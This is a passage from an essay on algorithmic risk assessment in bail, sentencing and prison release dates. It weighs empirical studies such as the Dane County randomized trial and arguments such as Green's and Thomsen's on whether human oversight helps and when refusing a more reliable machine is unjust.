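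The jail population changed much less than bail decisions did, presumably because many of the people who were spared money bail could have paid it. An opinion piece in The Hill describes the fall in Kentucky's detention rate as small and temporary. It also says that detention dropped dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted a risk tool and rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey almost abolished cash bail at the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the tool.

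Kentucky's recommendation seems to have influenced judges separately from the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright could separate the two because the recommendation applied only below a certain score and only from June 2011. She compared how bail decisions then changed above and below that cutoff. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40%. If judges would otherwise have spared 50 of 100 such defendants from money bail, they spared 65 to 70 with the recommendation. This is compatible with Stevenson's finding, since a judge who is undecided about a defendant near the cutoff is easier to sway than one who has made up her mind.

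In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023) reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges departed from the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Suppose judges used to be lenient with 50 of every 100 defendants with a given score, whatever their race, and are now lenient with 70 of every 100 white defendants and 60 of every 100 Black defendants. Both groups are better off, but there is now a gap between them. The judges might have known something relevant that the score left out, so the gap alone doesn't prove prejudice. The abstract of the current version no longer mentions this result, which is a reason for some caution.

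Judges in Virginia used their discretion to pursue an aim that the state's risk scores were not designed to serve. Virginia introduced the scores statewide in 2002 for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges did give longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones, but an earlier version of the paper found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

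Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised their scores, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency and kept doing so. A judge could say that she knew the risk but thought a boy of nineteen less to blame than a man of forty, though a researcher who looks only at reoffending will count her decision as a prediction error. If that was her reason for departing from the score, she was using her discretion as intended, and the state should have decided whether it wanted that leniency before buying a tool that worked against it.

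*Judging Risk*, which analysed Virginia's sentencing data and surveyed its judges, found that judges also varied widely in how they used the risk scores and were quite divided over how much the scores should matter. A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on whether his judge believed in the scores, even though they were meant to make sentences more consistent.

### Whether departures correct mistakes

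The most direct evidence on how judges fare when they override an algorithm comes from bail decisions in one American city from October 2016 onwards, a setting described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Courts there assign cases to judges almost at random, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, uses this to account for not knowing how people held in jail would have behaved if released. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

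A few of these judges are good at overriding the algorithm, though an average over all of them would hide this. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. A court that knew who they were could give them the hard cases. But it would need records of many overrides by each judge to tell skill from luck, and few courts keep such records.

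People can also notice a machine's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score didn't fit the case. A bail judge who sees little beyond the tool's inputs lacks that extra information.

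These results support using review to catch gross errors, such as a clerk's duplicate entry, more than they support letting judges adjust a score based on correct data whenever they feel uneasy about a defendant. A judge can catch a gross error just by noticing that something is badly wrong, but in ordinary cases her hunch would have to be more accurate than a pattern drawn from thousands of people to improve the score.

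### The Dane County trial

All these studies had to infer what would have happened under a different arrangement, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, it randomized whether officials at bail hearings saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The tool uses a person's age, charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime, each from 1 to 6, and includes a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula converts these into a recommendation. The official, a court commissioner whom the researchers call a judge, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person on a written promise.

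*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The table uses counts from a 2024 version of the paper.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge not shown the score | Judge shown the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
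| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge departed from the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% |

When judges saw the score, their decisions moved slightly towards it, but they still departed from it in about a quarter of cases. They set cash bail about as often as before, in 26% of cases rather than 25%. The score slightly changed who got cash bail but not how severe decisions were overall.

Showing judges the score didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. The researchers could test this despite the selective labels problem, because random assignment should put the same share of harmless people in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. If judges give signature bonds to 600 harmless people when they don't see the score and 580 when they do, they must have set needless cash bail for 20 more people in the group with scores, however many harmless people each group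 contained.

The PSA alone would have been harsher than the judges. It never decided cases by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but the counts show why the result went against it. In the group without scores, the PSA would have treated only 89 people more leniently than the judge did, so following it could have spared at most 89 people from needless bail. It would also have set bail for 195 people whom the judge released. If more than 89 of those 195 stayed out of trouble, the PSA would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did, even if bail was needless for all 89.

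The researchers found that judges alone did better than the PSA alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone whom the police later arrest again. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which did better, and the PSA didn't clearly do better at any ratio they tested. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts as the PSA, also recommended needless bail more often than judges did. That model is now old and had no case file to read, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

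The team also looked for a rule for when to show judges the score. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and the violence flag, which would have prevented about one mistake in every 100 cases.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reports the final results for the whole trial. When officials had the score, 28% of defendants were charged with or arrested for something new, compared with 27% when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The score did change some decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, and most of the rest got low cash bail.

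Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the PSA may have been poor at telling defendants apart. And only about 5% of defendants seemed to behave differently depending on the commissioner's bail decision. If the score moved roughly 6 decisions in 100 and 1 defendant in 20 responds to bail, it would have affected about 3 outcomes in 1,000. A benefit would have been hard to detect even with a much better score. But the second explanation can't account for why judges' accuracy didn't improve, because Ben-Michael and colleagues measured whether judges picked out the right people, not whether bail changed anyone's behaviour. The PSA's weak predictions are a better explanation for that result.

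### Why New York and Wisconsin seem to disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues found that a program could choose whom to detain much better than New York judges, whereas in Dane County the judges did better than the PSA score. The New York researchers trained their program on a huge set of local cases and let it find complicated patterns, while the PSA adds up points for a short list of facts.

The studies also compared the tools with judges differently. The New York study held the number of people detained equal, so the program could outperform judges only by better choosing whom to detain. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges set it for about 25%. Some of the PSA's unnecessary bail recommendations therefore resulted from the threshold the county had chosen, and a more lenient threshold might have improved the tool's results without improving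 its predictions.

The Dane County result rests on random assignment, whereas the 42% figure from New York comes from a simulation. It would be a mistake for a county to cite New York as a reason to adopt the PSA, or for a critic to cite Dane County as proof that no program could outperform a judge. The trial does show that a judge using a weak tool need not make better decisions than a judge alone. *Man and machine* similarly finds that, across the field, these aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

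### Someone to answer for the result

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk about the trial, Imai (2025) says that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". A score can make that harder. Albright thinks Kentucky's recommendations influenced judges partly by reducing the consequences they would face for mistakes. If a judge releases a man as the tool recommended and he hurts someone, she can say that she followed the recommendation.

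A recommendation to release may make a timid judge fairer by giving her cover, but a judge can also hide behind a recommendation to detain. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to legitimise punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it agrees with her hasn't given the defendant her reasons.

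Making judges answer to voters doesn't seem to help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who got into trouble changed little, but some people were detained because they happened to appear in court shortly before election day.

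### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules that require human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments justify using risky or flawed algorithms by promising that a person will oversee them.
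2. People mostly can't provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. So the promise leaves the danger in place while making the algorithm look acceptable.
4. It also moves the blame for bad results from the agency and the company that built the tool to the official who uses it.

Green supports the second premise with studies of how people use algorithms, including his own work with Yiling Chen. *Disparate Interactions* (2019) found that people who saw a risk score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and couldn't judge how accurate either the score or their own predictions were. The *Loomis* ruling fits the first premise, since the court relied on judges' discretion and on warnings, and nobody had shown that judges could use either well.

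Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision at all and that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence and decide whether to approve the tool. The agency could cite its officials as a safeguard only if it had shown that they catch the tool's mistakes.

Dane County did part of what Green asks by testing the tool in a randomized trial. But a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 every eligible defendant in custody would get a PSA. The final results came four years later. The trial found no harm from the tool, but with a worse one the county might have harmed many people before anyone knew.

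A critic could say that Green asks more of machines than anyone asks of new judges, who don't have to prove that they can predict who will miss court. If proof takes six years, a state with a good tool will spend those years detaining people whom the tool would have released. That serious harm is a reason to run trials quickly and to test a tool on past cases first. It isn't much of a reason to skip the proof, because officials can't tell whether a tool is good until they have tested it. The second premise is too strong if it means that people never catch errors, since the hotline staff caught some. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency could offer a result like that as its evidence.

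### What real review would need

A reviewer needs enough time to form her own view. A commissioner with forty hearings in a three-hour morning has four and a half minutes for each, including the time the lawyers spend talking. She could write down a provisional decision before she sees the score, so that she would be less likely to rely on it in place of her own judgment. Comparing her provisional and final decisions would also show how often the score changed her mind, and in which direction.

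She also needs information that the machine lacks. If she reads only the facts that went into the score, she can catch an arithmetic mistake but has little basis for a better prediction. A hearing can provide some of this information, so review works better with a hearing than with a file alone. Over time, she also needs to learn how her decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites the finding that people combined with AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, and argues that feedback could help people judge when the AI is right. In bail cases, this feedback can never show what the people she detained would have done if released.

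A human reviewer must have the authority to depart from the machine's recommendation on the decision that matters. Louisiana's parole board has no such authority over prisoners with moderate scores, so nobody reviews the result that keeps them in prison.

Finally, a judge should face no greater burden for rejecting the recommendation than for accepting it. If rejecting it requires a page of reasons and accepting it requires only a signature, a busy judge will accept it more often. Requiring a short reason either way would remove that pressure and give the defendant something to contest. Judges' fear of bad headlines is harder to remove, and the election study suggests that it is strong.

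### Whether a reviewer who rarely departs is deciding

Judge Joe always follows his program without using his own judgement, so he isn't deciding individual cases in any useful sense. But a reviewer who rarely departs from the recommendation isn't necessarily like Joe, because a careful judge with an excellent tool would have little to correct. Frequent departures don't prove that a reviewer is using the tool well either. The Dane County judges departed from the score in a quarter of cases, and seeing it did not make them significantly more accurate.

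A reviewer provides a real check only if she would depart from the program's recommendation when a case called for it. An agency could test this by mixing invented files into her ordinary work, each with a serious error such as a revocation listed twice or another prisoner's score. Two reviewers might each agree with the program in 98% of real cases, but if one notices 45 of 50 planted errors and the other notices 2, only the first is really reviewing the files. The test would be a fairly cheap way to identify reviewers who approve recommendations without checking them, though it wouldn't show whether a reviewer is good at judging remorse or danger.

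Close cases are less clear. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecutor wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official, Asmus, called it a close call and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He had listened to both sides and could have decided otherwise, so he is responsible for the release. But if he would have followed the opposite recommendation just as readily, the score determined the outcome, and in Dane County the score did not distinguish very well between defendants. A defendant in that position may have been released or jailed because of a score that meant very little, even though he had a hearing and a human made the decision.

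## When refusing a more reliable machine is unjust

The Dane County trial suggests that nobody would have lost much if the county had never used its risk score. But if a tool were clearly better than judges at deciding whom to release, refusing it would keep people in jail whom the state knew how to identify as safe. The law professor Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that calls for a right to a human decision may one day give way to calls for a right to a machine decision. If people had such a right, refusing the machine would wrong someone, though it isn't obvious whom.

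### Thomsen's argument for automated sentencing

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues for a program whose output would ordinarily fix the sentence:

1. A properly designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use the sentencing method that comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So we have a moral reason to use the program.
4. We ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
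5. The balance favours a method if there is a reason for it and all else is equal.
6. So, all else being equal, we ought to use a properly designed program.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a program would come closer to the just sentence than a judge would. Thomsen thinks a theory of just sentencing specifies which facts matter and how much, and that a program can weigh many facts without the mental shortcuts people rely on. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances before the program weighed them. He also denies that concerns about privacy, secrecy or bias are sufficient reason to prefer judges. The program needs only facts that a judge also needs, the state can publish the program's formula, and any unfairness in the theory would also affect a judge who applied it.

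He doesn't want the program to learn from past sentences, because he thinks courts punish too much, often dramatically so, and the program would repeat the excess. A weather program can learn from old records because they show whether it rained. Court records don't show whether a sentence was just, so programmers would have to write the theory in by hand.

But people disagree about the theory. Thomsen suggests weighting each theory's recommendation by how likely the theory is to be true. In his example, a theory with a 45% chance of being true recommends 30 days in prison, one with a 25% chance recommends 135, and one with a 30% chance recommends 180. The weighted average is about 101 days. He warns that the result might be very different if punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. Suppose, in his example, that the wrong done is proportional to the number of days by which a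 sentence is too long or too short. Between 30 and 135 days, each extra day has a 45% chance of being undeserved and a 55% chance of being deserved. The sentence should then be 135 days if a day too many is as bad as a day too few, but 30 days if it is a quarter worse.

So a program could apply its formula perfectly even if its makers had no good way to choose between one month and four and a half months. Ryberg has a similar worry about comparing sentencing algorithms. This problem leaves the first step of the argument unproven for sentencing, except where judges make plain mistakes.

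Thomsen's main worry is political. He thinks that punishment in some countries has grown harsher for decades, partly because politicians appeal to uninformed public demands for severity, and that judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. A sentencing program built under those conditions would probably start from a harsh theory of punishment, and no judge could soften its results. He concludes that automated sentencing may be something we shouldn't try, even if it is desirable in theory.

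Judges don't always resist such pressure. In the study of bail judges facing elections, judges were more willing to detain people just before the vote. But a government that wants harsher results can change a program's cut-off in an afternoon, while it would have to persuade or replace several hundred judges.

### Three hundred people in jail

Bail suits the argument better, because officials can check at least some predictions. Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants a year and its judges detain 300 of them. A program would detain 174, or 42% fewer, with no more crime, a reduction like the one Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for New York. The judges and the program would both detain the same 120 people.

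| | Program would detain | Program would release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges detain | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Judges release | 54 | 646 | 700 |
| Total | 174 | 826 | 1,000 |

If the court refuses the program, 126 more people will be in jail than if it adopts it. Under the program, 180 people whom the judges would jail would go free, and 54 whom the judges would release would go to jail.

Crime stays level only if the 54 would commit as many crimes as the 180 if released. Suppose 27 people in each group would commit one crime each. Then the judges falsely detain 153 of the 180, and the program falsely detains 27 of the 54. The difference is 126, the same as the difference between 180 and 54, and it would still be 126 if each group had 10 or 40 offenders. The net reduction in detentions is therefore entirely a reduction in false detentions.

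The 153 have a stronger complaint against whoever rejected the program, probably the legislature or the court's administrators, than against the judge, who may have done her best without it. Their complaint also depends on what officials knew, since a state offered an untested program could fairly say it had no reason to trust one.

The 27 harmless people whom the program would detain also have a complaint, whose strength depends on why a judge would have released them. If she would have released a man because she believed what his employer said in court, the program does not take into account something relevant, and he should be able to correct that at a hearing. If she would have released him because she was in a good mood, he has lost a piece of luck that could as easily have gone to someone else. The program would also change who the victims are, since 27 people would suffer crimes that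 the judges would have prevented and 27 others would escape crimes that the judges would have allowed.

Dworkin's principle that a state must give the risk of injustice its proper weight makes refusal hard to defend here. A state may turn down an improvement that costs too much, but the savings from this one may well cover its cost. If detention lasts 30 days on average and a night in jail costs $100, holding 126 fewer people saves $378,000 a year. The state would have to name some other advantage of the judges' decisions that was worth 126 needless detentions. It could cite the hearing, but it could use the program and still hold hearings for the people the program would detain.

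### Whether 126 is the right number to look at

The figure of 126 is the sum of gains and losses that fall on different people. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society like a single person, who may sensibly accept some pain now for more pleasure later. The freedom of 180 strangers doesn't compensate a harmless man among the 54 for his month in jail.

This objection is strongest when a policy does one person great harm so that many others can each gain a little. In the example, everyone stands to lose about the same. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who also opposes adding up benefits across people, argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that when the claims on both sides are equally serious, the larger number can break the tie. If we pair each of the 27 harmless people whom only the program would detain with one of the 153 whom only the judges would detain, 126 of the 153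 are left unpaired, which would break the tie in the program's favour. John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), denied that numbers matter even when the claims are equally serious, and preferred to toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. But a coin toss wouldn't favour the judges either, so his view gives the state no reason to refuse the program.

The objection has more force if the losses aren't equal. Suppose the 180 would each have spent a week in jail, and the 54 would each spend six months there. Adopting the program would then spare 180 weeks of detention and impose about 1,400. Or suppose 50 of the 54 are young men from one poor neighbourhood, while the 180 come from all over the city. Jorgensen would say the men in that neighbourhood bear more than their fair share. A state that looked only at the total number of people detained would miss both problems, so it needs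 to know who the 54 are and how long it would hold them.

The state does harm whether or not it adopts the program, because judges and jailers already lock up the 180 on its behalf. This answers the objection that adopting the program would do harm to the 54, while leaving things alone would only allow harm to the 180, and that doing harm is worse. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule rejected this kind of objection in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), because a government always has to choose some policy and is responsible for whichever it picks. They used the point to defend executions if these deter enough murders. Many readers think it is too weak to support that conclusion, but the bail example doesn't depend on it.

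The distinction between what the state does and what it allows matters more when we compare detention with crime. Officials detain people, but released defendants commit their own crimes, which the state at most allows. If that makes a false detention harder to justify than a false release, it counts in favour of a program that detains fewer people for the same amount of crime. It also affects how the court may use the program, because the court could instead keep detaining 300 people but choose them better, which would prevent more crime without reducing the number detained. If the court refused to do this, future victims could complain because the state owes them protection, but they couldn't complain that the state had detained them needlessly.

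### Release dates

Calculating a release date should be the easiest job to give to a machine, because the law fixes the answer.

Louisiana often holds prisoners past their release dates. The U.S. Department of Justice found that the state had done this to 1,108 of the 4,135 people it released between January and April 2022, half of them for 29 days or more. The Justice Department later sued the state over what it called outdated and unreliable systems. According to Law360, plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in August 2026 say the state held more than 1,200 people too long between the end of August 2024 and the end of 2025. That would be about 75 a month, down from 277, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case, and the plaintiffs' lawyer sees no sign of improvement. According to WBRZ's *Louisiana auditors again ding prison officials* (2026), state auditors have faulted the corrections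 department's checks on release calculations in five consecutive reports. Louisiana's attorney general calls the lawsuits a money grab and says her office has worked for years to build a new system and train people to use it.

Lisa Andres, one of the plaintiffs, says she spent 101 extra days in jail and got out the day after the department calculated her release date. Her lawyer says that in 2012 the department's study found that staff took 79 days on average to calculate a release date after they had all the documents. A program could do it in seconds. If Louisiana had a working program and didn't use it, nobody could defend the delay by appealing to the value of human judgement. Andres doesn't need a right to a machine to make her case, because if her account is correct, the state had no authority to hold her. A working program would only remove the state's excuse that the arithmetic is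 difficult.

In Arizona, the machine got the date wrong. A 2019 law let some nonviolent prisoners who joined classes or drug treatment earn three days' credit for every seven they served, instead of one for every six. On a sentence of 1,000 days, that brings release forward from about day 857 to day 700. StateScoop reported that the prison department didn't adjust its software for the new formula, despite warnings from its employees. Jenkins (2021), in *Whistleblowers*, reported claims that hundreds of eligible people were still in prison as a result. Staff were trying to do the calculations by hand, according to Gizmodo. The department admitted that the software couldn't apply the law but denied holding anyone late. In Whistleblower Network News, an employee describes a prisoner who lost his phone calls for 30 days because someone had entered a disciplinary action by mistake and staff had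 no way to remove it.

In Britain, by contrast, the best-known mistakes are releases of prisoners who should have stayed in custody. In October 2025 a prison in Essex freed Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender whom it should have handed over for deportation. Owens (2026), in *Independent Review into Releases in Error*, concludes that reception staff probably didn't understand a code on the discharge list. The Ministry of Justice's *Releases in Error* (2026) counts 179 mistaken releases in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, 32% fewer than the year before. These counts tend to rise as prisons discover more cases. Q Radio reports that the ministry first announced 91 for April to October 2025 and later raised the number to 129.

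Prisons in England and Wales have used a program to calculate release dates since 2024. Officials told Owens that it was 99.996% accurate, but that figure counts only the faults people reported. Owens found no persuasive evidence that the program had reduced errors yet, because its results depend on what staff type in. One prison released a man 36 days early because nobody had recorded one of his sentences, and he stayed at large for 579 days and committed another offence. A perfect calculator using the same record would have given the same wrong date. It also wouldn't have stopped prisons from wrongly freeing 38 people in 2024 under an early-release scheme. The scheme excluded anyone in custody for breaching a restraining order, but these prisoners were there under a repealed version of the offence.

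The ministry then checked 386 releases that it had thought were correct. It found that prisons had let two people out too early and held 14 too long. Half of those 14 were held a single day too long, and none more than 12 days. The sample is small, and Owens doubts that it shows the true rate of mistaken releases. Still, it contained seven times as many mistakes against prisoners as in their favour, and only the mistaken releases appear in the yearly statistics. A government that tests a program against those statistics will learn whether it prevents cases like Kebatu's, but not whether it gets people out on time.

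### When refusal wrongs someone

These cases suggest that refusing a machine wrongs the people it would free when it meets five conditions:

- It measures what the law actually allows the state to detain people for.
- Tests on the kind of people it will assess show that it reduces false detention without a serious rise in crime.
- Anyone it would detain can challenge the result before someone who has the power to release them.
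- No cheaper change to the way people make the decision would do as much good.
- Something prevents officials from turning it into a harsher tool.

A release-date program that applies the current law easily meets the condition about measurement. Louisiana's TIGER score doesn't obviously meet it, since the state built the score to choose classes and treatment. Most sentencing programs fail it until someone can say what a just sentence is. The condition about testing requires fewer false detentions, not just high accuracy. There must also be a challenge that works, even when everybody agrees about the facts, as the case of the Arizona prisoner who couldn't get a wrong entry removed shows.

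A more reliable machine should also be compared with cheaper remedies. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text message reminders cut missed court dates in New York City by 21%, and that a clearer summons form cut them by 13%. The study covered people summonsed for minor offences, so the effect might be smaller among defendants whom a judge would consider jailing. But a court that detains people mainly because it fears they won't come back should try reminders first, then compare the program with judges whose defendants get them. Human checks can also help with release dates. In March 2026 the Crown Courts began hourly checks for cases in which someone's custody status had changed, and the Ministry of Justice says they prevented ten mistaken releases in a month.

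A risk of misuse doesn't always justify refusal. Suppose the program detains 174 people when the court uses it properly, but politicians might later change the cut-off so that it detains 400. Judges would detain 300 in either case. Refusing the program then leads to fewer detentions on average only if the chance of misuse is above about 56%. That threshold would be higher if the politicians who could change the cut-off would also pass laws that made judges harsher.

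A state could try to escape these conditions by making sure its machines never meet them. It could refuse to pay for a test, or provide no way to challenge the results, and then say it was right to reject the program. Missing proof excuses a refusal only while the state is making a reasonable effort to get it. If results from past cases are as promising as those from New York, a state that won't even test the program is already giving too little weight to the people it may be holding needlessly. That doesn't mean the state must let the program decide cases before the test ends.

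### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

From 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whom to detain. It rated how dangerous each person was and how likely they were to abscond, then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. In 2017 ICE changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people it rated as low risk. Officers could still see the ratings.

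A federal judge in New York considered the results in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020). Until mid-2017, the local ICE office had released about 47% of the people the program rated low risk. Over the next two years or so, it released about 3%. The software change can't explain the whole drop, since officers could overrule the software and the new administration wanted more detention. The judge ordered the office to stop applying a blanket policy and to assess each person individually.

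An office that refused to use the altered program would have wronged nobody. The program's release option no longer depended on the risks that the law told officers to consider, and using the program did not reduce false detentions. A detainee could later ask an immigration judge for bond, but might wait weeks in custody first.

The original version of the program is a harder case. Suppose ICE had shown in 2013 that the program would free many harmless people and met every condition except the one about misuse. A critic who predicted what happened in 2017, which was roughly the kind of capture Thomsen fears, would have been right. Yet ICE didn't need software to stop releasing people, as the government's no-bond policy later showed. The program's ratings even helped the detainees in New York, because they showed how many low-risk people the office was holding. Congress could have built on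 this by requiring ICE to publish every change to the program and the agency's release rate for each level of risk. With that requirement, refusing the original program would have been much harder to justify.

### Machines that may only release people

A stricter safeguard would let machines order release but never detention. In the bail example, the program would free 826 people, including the 180 whom the judges would have held. The other 174 would go before a judge, who would detain 120 and release 54.

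| Who decides | Detained | Harmless people detained, compared with judges alone | Crimes, compared with judges alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 300 | – | – |
| Program alone | 174 | 126 fewer | No change |
| Program may only release | 120 | 153 fewer | 27 more |

Many of the objections to machines in earlier sections don't apply to release. A defendant who goes home doesn't need a hearing or an explanation, and nobody has condemned him. The people who remain would also get better hearings, because a court with time to give each of its 1,000 defendants four and a half minutes could give each of these 174 about 26. Kentucky extended a similar scheme across the state in 2017. Under it, court staff release many people charged with minor nonviolent offences without waiting for a judge, if their risk scores are low enough.

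This leads to 27 more crimes, because the court frees the 180 without also detaining the 54 to offset the crimes they would commit. If the only other choice is to leave everything to judges, freeing the 180 is still better unless a false release is more than about five and two-thirds times as bad as a false detention. Some people would put the ratio higher for violent crime, and they could let the program release only the safest people. If 4 of the safest 100 among the 180 would commit a crime, the court would free 96 harmless people and allow 4 more crimes.

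A ban on machine detention may also protect people less than it seems to. The judge would know that every defendant who came before her was someone the program had not released. If this made her more cautious and she detained 40 of the 54, the program would in effect have detained them, even though she signed the orders. The court could watch for this by recording how often judges release people in this group and comparing the rate with earlier years.

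Release dates need a different version. In Louisiana, a prisoner whose sentence has ended can stay in jail until someone finishes the paperwork. The state could instead have a program set the date and require the prison to release him that day unless an official gave a lawful reason to keep him. The British cases show the danger, since a program would also free someone whose other sentence nobody had recorded. Giving officials a day or two to check for other warrants would catch some of these cases, and the delay would still be far shorter than the 101 days Andres says she lost.

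For bail, a ban on machine detention is a good starting point, but it shouldn't be absolute. Suppose voters won't accept any more crime, so the legislature will agree to use the program either for everyone or not at all. Refusing on principle to let a machine detain anyone would then protect 27 harmless people but keep 153 others in jail. The 27 should get a prompt hearing before a judge who can release them, but their claim to a hearing doesn't justify keeping the 153 in jail.
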